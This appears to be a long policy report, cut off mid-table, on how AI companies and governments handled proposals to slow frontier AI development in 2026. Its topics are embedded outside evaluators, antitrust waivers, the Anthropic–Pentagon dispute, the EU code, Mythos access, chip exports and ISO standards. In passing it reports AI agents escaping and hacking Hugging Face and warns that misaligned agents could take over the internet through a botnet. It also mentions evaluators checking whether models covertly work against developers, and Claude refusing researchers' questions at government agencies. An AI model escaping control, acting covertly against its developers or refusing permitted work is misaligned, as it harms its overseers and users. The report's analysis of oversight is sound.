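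The statement's signatories requested the means to slow development later, without committing themselves or their employers to slowing down now. Senior people from competing companies signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Amodei. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted them to start designing the mechanisms for coordination before the government got involved.

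In the race models of Han and colleagues, this kind of reassurance is enough only when the risk of disaster is high. The employees seem to have thought their companies needed more than reassurance, since they wrote that each was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

### Amodei's September essay

By then, OpenAI had slowed down alone without needing a pact or waiver, though only after an embarrassing accident. Its agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face in July, and it then stopped training its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little more than two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-September, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

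Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that the scientist Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. Another employee, Jon Benton, had recently left and accused AI companies of underinvesting in safety.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that the agents that hacked Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of misaligned systems could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio objected in *Creating an AI cartel under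 the guise of geopolitics* (2026) that he never explains how he arrived at this forecast. The objection is fair, since the urgency of his plan depends a good deal on that timeline.

Amodei did not propose to halt training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and outsiders to confirm that they had. An extra year or two before models become critically capable, he argued, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

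| Step | What Anthropic would do alone | What it asked of others |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside assessors continuing, employee-like access | Governments should require the same of other frontier companies |
| Coordination within democracies | Nothing specific, since this step needs rivals | Companies should agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government mediation or relief from competition law |
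| Global coordination | Nothing specific | The United States and its allies should seek agreements with authoritarian governments and find ways to verify them |

Anthropic thus committed to being monitored but not to slowing down. Amodei also opposed a slowdown by American companies that left Chinese ones free to catch up. The Indian Express reports that he wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and widen the US lead over the next three to five years, which he thought would leave more room to negotiate limits. He suggested starting with narrow agreements, as he did again at the Security Council later that month, and working towards a mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Chinese officials might reasonably ask why China should sign such a limit after the US had used export controls to make its terms more favourable to itself.

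### The replies

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that leaders of the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their replies differed in substance. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, which was a definite commitment but did not limit training. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed to the right path and linked it to his own July proposal for an industry-wide standards body. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reposted an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release.

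Anthropic was a major customer for the data centres of Musk's company, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Altman told Fortune on the same day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because doing so would be "ill-advised" amid growing concern about safety. If safety was the main reason, that decision was a more credible signal than a post on X, because it required a greater sacrifice.

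Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed outside evaluators but warned against letting a few organisations control AI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with the whole approach. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes his view that a company that lacks confidence in a product should not release it. This makes the company clearly responsible, but it doesn't address harm during training or testing, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped.

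Meta opposed pacing most firmly. Mark Zuckerberg argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*). He rejected government review before release and instead offered to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the employees' statement in July and warned of unprecedented social and safety risks, so even a very senior employee's signature is weak evidence of what a company will do.

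### The argument over a waiver

Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for competitors to have certain safety conversations. Altman replied on 13 September that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law. His chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because existing law probably allows companies to discuss how to test models, while an agreement on how quickly to build them is much riskier legally.

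US officials were skeptical of the request. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion and named no company. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' approach to Congress and regulators as a request for a broad exemption, which is much more than Amodei's essay asked for. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that members of Congress also had doubts.

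Other officials thought the companies were asking for something they already had. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. Competitors could use the same approach to warn each other about a dangerous model behaviour. But the statement does not cover agreements on output or release dates, so it would not protect an agreement to slow development.

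The government is partly responsible for the uncertainty. In December 2024 the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Trump administration asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*.

By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's about not waiting for one. The plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement, and several executives' praise for the same essay may not amount to one. Still, the lawsuit made caution look sensible. Alaga and Schuett had advised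 companies to make their promises separately, and the phrase "we will do the same" would be hard to explain in court.

### How embedded evaluators make a promise checkable

If a company promises to suspend a training run until it has better safeguards, outsiders can see only that no new model appears, which would also be true if the company had secretly continued. An evaluator with access to the training systems can check whether the run has stopped and ask the engineers what they are working on instead. The evaluator can also check whether the model a company tests is the one it releases. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders audited differed from the version OpenAI deployed.

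Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their results less reliable. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

Anthropic announced its first partnership on 18 September, with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. On 15 October it said that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests models, had received desks, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. The table compares the arrangements.

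| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty | Model behaviour and safeguards | Less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
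| OpenAI | Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI behaviour | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, with access to selected material |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run, and monitoring | First phase covers one training run |
| OpenAI | Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing of results on unreleased models |
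| OpenAI | Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models | Training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Only METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to what the two chief executives promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but concludes that the company has not met Altman's pledge. Goodfire's role looks to him much like contract work. OpenAI calls the current arrangement a first phase, and Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, so the shortfall may be temporary.

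Access depends mainly on the company's consent. OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Before Anthropic softened its position, Reuters learned that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot now veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can say publicly if it thinks they go too far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work. These rights matter because a company that refuses to show evaluators something must expect the public to hear about the refusal.

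According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal authority, but an AI company could end its arrangement when the contract runs out, and the public would learn little beyond the fact that it had ended. Political pressure makes it harder for a company to withdraw. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presented its assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord, and that California sued the company in the same week.

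Independence also depends on money and personal ties. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, though it says pooled or government money should eventually replace its funding. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI except the cost of computing and workspace, and METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics have nevertheless questioned METR's links to Anthropic's investors and staff. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting out minimum conditions. They wrote that frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. Whether Accenture meets the second condition depends on how much other work it does for Anthropic.

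### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI showed how sensitive such conversations can be. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

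The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what information was shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts may be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing what he believes is his job. Whoever is right, employees who are unsure what they may share have good reason to tell evaluators less.

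OpenAI's terms for its new assessors deal with part of this problem. Apollo Research's staff may talk to employees, but they can publish what they learn that way only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The restriction on publishing protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's account of a hidden problem may be impossible for anyone else to confirm. METR had proposed private staff interviews in October, before either company announced its terms.

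### The November follow-up and the companies' positions

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned from agreements between companies to legislation. He proposed five principles for a US law:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must submit to testing and auditing.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
4. They must observe speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement.
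5. They must pace the frontier of AI.

Anthropic had already begun working with evaluators, and Amodei said it had taken other first steps towards following the principles voluntarily. The rest of the plan needs Congress to pass a statute. This would also avoid much of the competition problem, because companies that obey the same law do not have to make an agreement with each other.

Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that the first two would have much effect. Major developers already test their models, and a company could write a risk report that technically complied with a law but revealed little. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its real policy.

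Pielemeier and colleagues compared five companies' policy statements and found that the companies disagreed most about whether to slow or stop development. The table draws on this comparison.

| Company | Control over a release | Outside checks | Wider coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New agency that could block dangerous models | Independent assessors, with random assignment | Possible treaty with China on recursive self-improvement |
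| OpenAI | Stronger federal testing centre, with no stated view on whether it could halt a release | Independent audits required by state laws | State laws as a route to a national standard |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body | Annual audits by established firms | Federal lead on national security |
| Microsoft (2023) | Licences for models and for the data centres that train them | Testing tied to the licence | Advance notice of large training runs |
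| Meta | No review before release | No mention of external audits | Cooperation between US companies and the US government |

There was considerable disagreement behind the September endorsements. Anthropic would let an agency stop its models, while Google, whose AI chief praised the essay, prefers certification to giving an agency the power to block models. Microsoft's position looks almost as strict as Anthropic's, but it dates from 2023, long before the current models. Written policies are a better guide than the replies on X because they specify who would make the final decision. Even so, Zuckerberg signed the White House accord, which provides for outside auditors, although his own essay never mentions them.

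### Charges of self-interest

Anthropic was arguably ahead of its competitors when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and described a potential $30 trillion market. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks why the leading company should decide the pace. If all companies slowed equally, the leader would keep its lead.

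Il Foglio argues that rules Anthropic adopts voluntarily put it at a disadvantage until the government imposes them on its rivals, after which they may hurt the rivals more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that large companies can afford regulation more easily than new ones, and that makers of open models may pose the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, likewise objected to a small group of companies writing the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver.

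Amodei acknowledges that his advocacy has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own benefit. His defenders can point out that he opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules, and that he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with regulations. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would ask for the opposite on both points. He has also written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

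A leading company's request for rules that also bind its rivals is weaker evidence of cynicism than critics suggest. In the race models, a developer that sincerely prefers safety also needs its rivals bound, because it would otherwise lose to them. The details of the rules are better evidence of motive, such as whether small developers are exempt and whether the regulator could block the leader's own next model. Anthropic's proposal for an agency with that power counts in its favour, but its choice of its own evaluators does not. The critics are right that someone else should eventually choose them.

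### What changed in government conduct

Within three weeks of Amodei's essay, the US administration had set up an incident hotline with China and signed an accord with six companies. The accord endorsed outside auditors, which was a real change of position for administration officials, who had previously distrusted them. In November Amodei noted that the accord advocated steps similar to his own first step.

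But the essay was only one of several possible causes. The July escape gave officials, employees and executives the same reason to act at about the same time. Governments usually prepare a state visit for months, so negotiators may well have discussed the hotline with China before Amodei published his essay. To show that he persuaded officials, researchers would need drafts or testimony that record what those officials intended in August.

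The administration accepted outside checks, which the companies had already offered and which required almost nothing of the government. It did not grant a waiver or limit the pace of development, and Trump said that the United States was not going to put on the brakes. This is consistent with limited persuasion, but also with an administration that wanted a visible response to the July incident and chose the easiest one available.

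The Justice Department's response is easier to connect to the companies' request, because Woodward addressed the frontier developers directly and his department was reportedly considering new guidance. But the department had already opened its inquiry into replacement guidelines in February, seven months before the essay. The executives may still have influenced what the guidance will cover.

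## Disputes between AI companies and governments

The companies had already offered to admit outside auditors when the US administration endorsed the idea in September 2026, so the agreement between them and the administration is weak evidence of who influenced whom. A dispute is better evidence of relative power because the two sides want incompatible things and at least one has to settle for less. The losses each side accepts before giving way also indicate how much it cares. In four recent disputes, companies faced governments acting as customers, regulators, export controllers or, in one case, outsiders asking for access.

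### Limits on military use of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024. In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and argued that existing surveillance law had not anticipated AI. The department did not want a supplier to have any say over lawful military operations.

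Anthropic had little leverage over the department. Its restrictions were only contractual, because it could neither see how the department used Claude nor switch it off. It could refuse to change the terms and risk losing an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, and Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had much more leverage. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

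Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. He made the formal designation on 3 March, under two separate laws. On 4 March his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still negotiating and emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, which the company estimated could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, many times the value of the contract. The government offered no evidence against this estimate.

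Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures against the company on 26 March. Her decision, *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, records a large concession by the government, whose lawyers accepted that military contractors could keep using Claude for their other work. On 27 August she ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

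The other case, in Washington, D.C., concerned the second law. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the courts reached different results because the law in Lin's case requires a hostile motive and the appeals court's majority held that the second law does not. The appeals judges did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no such motive, but the dissenting judge thought that the second law also required one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the matter turned "on what Anthropic does,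 not why Anthropic does it".

The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. This fear has some basis, because a developer decides how its next model behaves. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, likewise objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The majority also relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. Lin gave little weight to refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because they involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

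By 10 September, the department had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). The next day, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposes the request. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

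Anthropic's competitor OpenAI stated in July that its defence contracts have similar limits, ruling out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If those terms are as firm as they sound, the department accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic, and the dispute was mainly about who decides and who criticises in public. Amodei had dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Only the wording of the contracts could show whether he or OpenAI is right.

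### The EU code of practice

The European Commission wanted developers of general-purpose AI to follow a voluntary code of practice with detailed measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies wanted legal certainty with as few new duties as possible. They could refuse to sign the code, but the Commission could enforce the AI Act whether or not they signed. They could also keep their models out of Europe, but they would lose sales there.

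About 26 companies were among the first signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral (Euronews, 2025). Meta refused to sign and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the rest "overreach", according to TechInformed. No Chinese developer signed.

Meta still had to comply with the AI Act after refusing to sign the EU code of practice. Its duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, as did those of other providers, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers outside the code have to demonstrate compliance by other means. Signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The companies were therefore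 choosing between two ways of complying with the same law, and most chose the one that looked less burdensome. European standards may eventually provide a third way to comply.

The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. That was an overstatement, since Meta refused, but the code was certainly less voluntary than the pledges companies made to the White House. Leaving Europe to avoid the Act would have been expensive because the market is so large. Chinese developers may have had fewer European sales to protect, which would help explain why they did not sign.

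The European Commission's list of signatories still includes neither Meta nor any Chinese developer. A signature only shows how a company chose to deal with its regulator, and may not have changed how the company builds its models. The Act also excludes defence, so a European defence ministry and its supplier would have to settle limits like Anthropic's by contract.

### First access to Claude Mythos Preview

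On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had apparently found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, as the law firm CMS reports in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. An organisation with such a model can repair its own software or attack someone else's. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, so it withheld the model from the public and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing.

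Anthropic chose 12 American technology companies as its main partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and gave access to about 40 other organisations without naming them, according to The Decoder. It later added more partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack on their software could affect over 100 million people. Choosing partners whose software reaches many people is a sensible way to limit total harm, and users everywhere benefit when a partner repairs a widely used program. But it favours large software makers over organisations such as the operator of a small country's electricity network, and no government outside the United States had a say in the choice.

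Foreign cyber agencies wanted at least to understand the model, but they had little to bargain with. A European regulator's main threat is to keep a product off the market, which does not work when the company is not offering it there. Governments could have obstructed Anthropic's sales of other models in Europe, but they mostly asked for contact with the company. When POLITICO questioned officials from eight European agencies, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Senior American officials had received briefings before any outsider got access. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* reports that the European Commission would need US permission for access. This trade-press account needs better confirmation, but later events made it plausible.

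On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public and stopped extending access to Mythos 5. Some Glasswing members kept access to the older Preview, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Less than ten weeks before the ban, Anthropic itself had chosen who received its most sensitive technology.

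The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In July, OpenAI listed cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so some of the governments that Anthropic had left waiting now had another supplier. But OpenAI is also American, so the department could restrict its exports in the same way.

### Chip exports to China

Nvidia wanted to sell AI chips in China, while the US government wanted to keep China from getting the most powerful ones. Nvidia had nothing useful to withhold, since the government was asking it not to export. It could only argue that export controls cost the United States money and helped Chinese competitors. The government could refuse a licence, and it has barred Nvidia from selling its leading processors to China since 2022 (Fortune, 2025).

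In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls. It reversed this in July after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met officials at the White House, according to *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China*. In August the government asked Nvidia for 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AIwire (2025) reports that the arrangement also covered a chip made by its competitor AMD. Senators objected that selling export licences defeated the purpose of the controls. Caixin Global's *Nvidia Welcomes US Nod to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reports that the administration also allowed exports of the more powerful H200 in December.

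These reversals are the best evidence in any of the four disputes that a company can persuade a government to give way. But Huang's meeting may not have been decisive, because Washington was also bargaining with Beijing over tariffs and rare earths that year. Persuading Washington was not enough, because China's government had to agree to the sales too.

A Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200 chips in China by late February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reports that by May the United States had licensed about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, but security concerns in Beijing were holding up shipments. Nvidia's finance chief said the company had earned nothing from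 the approved sales and did not know whether China would allow the imports, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA expects no China data center revenue even after H200 export approval*.

### Refusal and delay

| Dispute | What the company could withhold | What the government could do anyway | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use of Claude | Consent to two uses | Switch supplier and bar Anthropic from defence work | Neither on the terms, but Anthropic lost the work |
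| EU code | A signature | Enforce the AI Act | Most companies signed; Meta refused the code but remains under the Act |
| Mythos models | Access | United States: restrict exports. Others: ask for access, or turn to a rival | European agencies waited; Anthropic obeyed the US order |
| Chips for China | Nothing the US government wanted | United States: refuse licences. China: block imports | The United States in part; China had not by May 2026 |

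A company can refuse a government's request when the government needs its consent and would rather do without the product than compel the company to provide it. Anthropic never agreed to the two military uses, and Hegseth did not carry out his threat to compel it. But he could turn to other suppliers, so the refusal did little to stop the department from using AI for those purposes.

A company with no substitute has more bargaining power. In April, less than two months after Trump had said the government would never do business with Anthropic again, White House officials held talks with Amodei about working together on Mythos. Reuters listed Anthropic among the companies at the December meeting on the White House accord. The government had tried to exclude Anthropic completely and then partly gave up, which is a modest exception to the gatekeeper argument that states decide which private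 actors take part. Having no substitute is also a risk, because a government is more likely to compel a company, or restrict its exports, when no competitor can provide the same thing.

A company can usually only delay a government that has a clear legal power and is willing to use it. Lin's injunction protected most of Anthropic's business for months, and without it the company might have lost many customers before any court ruled. The injunction did not stop the department from changing suppliers. Delay favoured the government in Nvidia's case, because the company could not sell a restricted chip while it argued for a licence.

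### Dependence on a home government

A neutral party between countries has to be able to keep its promises to both sides. Anthropic could not have guaranteed a European agency access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, because the Commerce Department could override any such guarantee, and its ban covered allies as well as rivals. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon did not make it neutral either, since Amodei continued to favour restricting China's access to advanced chips and the company still sought government work.

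Beijing had security concerns about Nvidia's chips even though the company wanted to sell to both the United States and China. OpenAI's ties to Washington are more personal. Caroline Zier, who leads its strategic initiatives on national security, was previously deputy chief of staff to the US defence secretary. In November 2026 she urged caution about what the United States shares in any AI talks with China. Her advice may be good, but a Chinese official would have little reason to see OpenAI as impartial. Washington would be just as suspicious of Chinese developers, which answer to their own government.

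Companies can still carry messages that both governments want delivered, such as a warning about a software flaw that threatens everyone. They are much less suited to proposing terms on which the two governments disagree, because either government could suspect that the proposal came from the other.

### Disputes that never become public

The Anthropic case is unusually well documented because the company sued and the government had to produce its records. A company that accepts a government's terms leaves no such record. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Some may have given in without an argument, while others may have agreed on limits privately. Companies that expect to lose usually avoid a fight, so public disputes probably make companies look more defiant than they are. Successful lobbying is also missing from these disputes,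 because a company that gets a draft rule softened has no need to defy it later.

The four cases are also a narrow sample. Two involve Anthropic, which could afford a long lawsuit, and three involve a US administration that reversed its decisions on the H20 and the Mythos models within months. Small countries barely appear. If a developer ignores a request from a ministry in a country whose market it hardly needs, there may be no dispute to report, even though companies could have the most power in such cases.

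Studying every case of one kind would give a fairer picture of these disputes than studying only the famous ones. For example, in January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Comparing the terms each supplier accepted would show how often companies won exceptions without a public dispute, though some of the most important contracts would probably remain secret.

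## Standards bodies and how voluntary standards become obligations

Companies can often influence a rule more easily by helping to write it than by fighting it afterwards, and technical standards let them do this with little publicity. A standard is voluntary when a committee publishes it, but it can end up close to law because legislators, customers and courts need an agreed description of what a careful company does, and a published standard may be the only one available.

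### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO and IEC are private organisations, but their members represent countries, with one national body for each. In their joint subcommittee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42, every participating country has one vote. Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) gives the subcommittee's membership as 39 participating countries and 26 observers. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* gives later figures of 45 and 25.

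A standard normally goes through these steps:

1. A national member proposes a topic, and the members vote on whether to start work. ISO and IEC do not choose topics themselves.
2. The national members nominate experts, who write a draft in a working group.
3. SC 42's members comment on the draft, and the experts revise it.
4. The national members vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
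5. If the vote leads to technical changes, the members hold a final ballot with the same thresholds. ISO and IEC then publish the standard.

The committees aim for consensus before they vote. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, with no important group still opposed on a substantial point. Unanimity isn't necessary, but a few determined countries can hold up a text for months.

An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, and committees typically revise it every five years, sometimes earlier. Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after Claude Mythos Preview, so a committee that started work on the first model's dangers would barely have had a draft when the second appeared.

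ISO and IEC have quicker routes to a standard. An outside organisation can submit a specification it has already written, and the members then vote on it. Roberts and Ziosi warn that this is still slow compared with AI development, and that a company's text may become a standard with less scrutiny than usual.

### Who takes part

National members send delegations, whose positions usually come from domestic committees where companies, academics and officials debate the drafts. Governments' influence varies by country. China's member of ISO is a government agency, while the US member, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private nonprofit. So although ISO is a non-national actor, some of its members' votes are close to government votes.

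A company has no vote of its own, but a multinational can place employees on several countries' committees. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that established technology companies do this to influence national positions and, through them, the international text. One said that big companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five hours. Small businesses and poorer countries also have trouble keeping up. One participant thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedure, which is as long as some standards take to write.

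Poorer countries have an equal vote but much less influence than others, because their delegates often abstain and abstentions don't count in the final ballots. Bringing in more people has also had a drawback, since newcomers sometimes reopened questions that the others had nearly settled.

OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from the standards committee SC 42. Internet companies had to agree on standards for their equipment to work together, but a chatbot works without an agreed safety standard. AI developers have preferred faster groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. The people with the most influence over SC 42's texts therefore often do not build frontier models, which limits how much the committee knows and how far developers feel bound by its work.

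All this evidence comes from interviews, because there is little public data on who drafts standards and none on who adopts them. Some interviewees had an interest in promoting or criticising particular organisations. Roberts and Ziosi tried to balance this by interviewing officials and companies that use standards as well as the people who write them.

### Management standards and technical tests

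SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in 2023. An organisation that follows it sets a policy on AI, assigns responsibility, assesses risks, checks its own performance and corrects problems. An outside certifier can audit these arrangements. Anthropic and other companies have adopted the standard.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence that a company manages AI in an orderly way. It doesn't show that any particular model is safe, because the standard sets no test that a model must pass and no level of danger at which work must stop. A company that faithfully follows its procedures could get the certificate even if its safety threshold is weak.

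| Document | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
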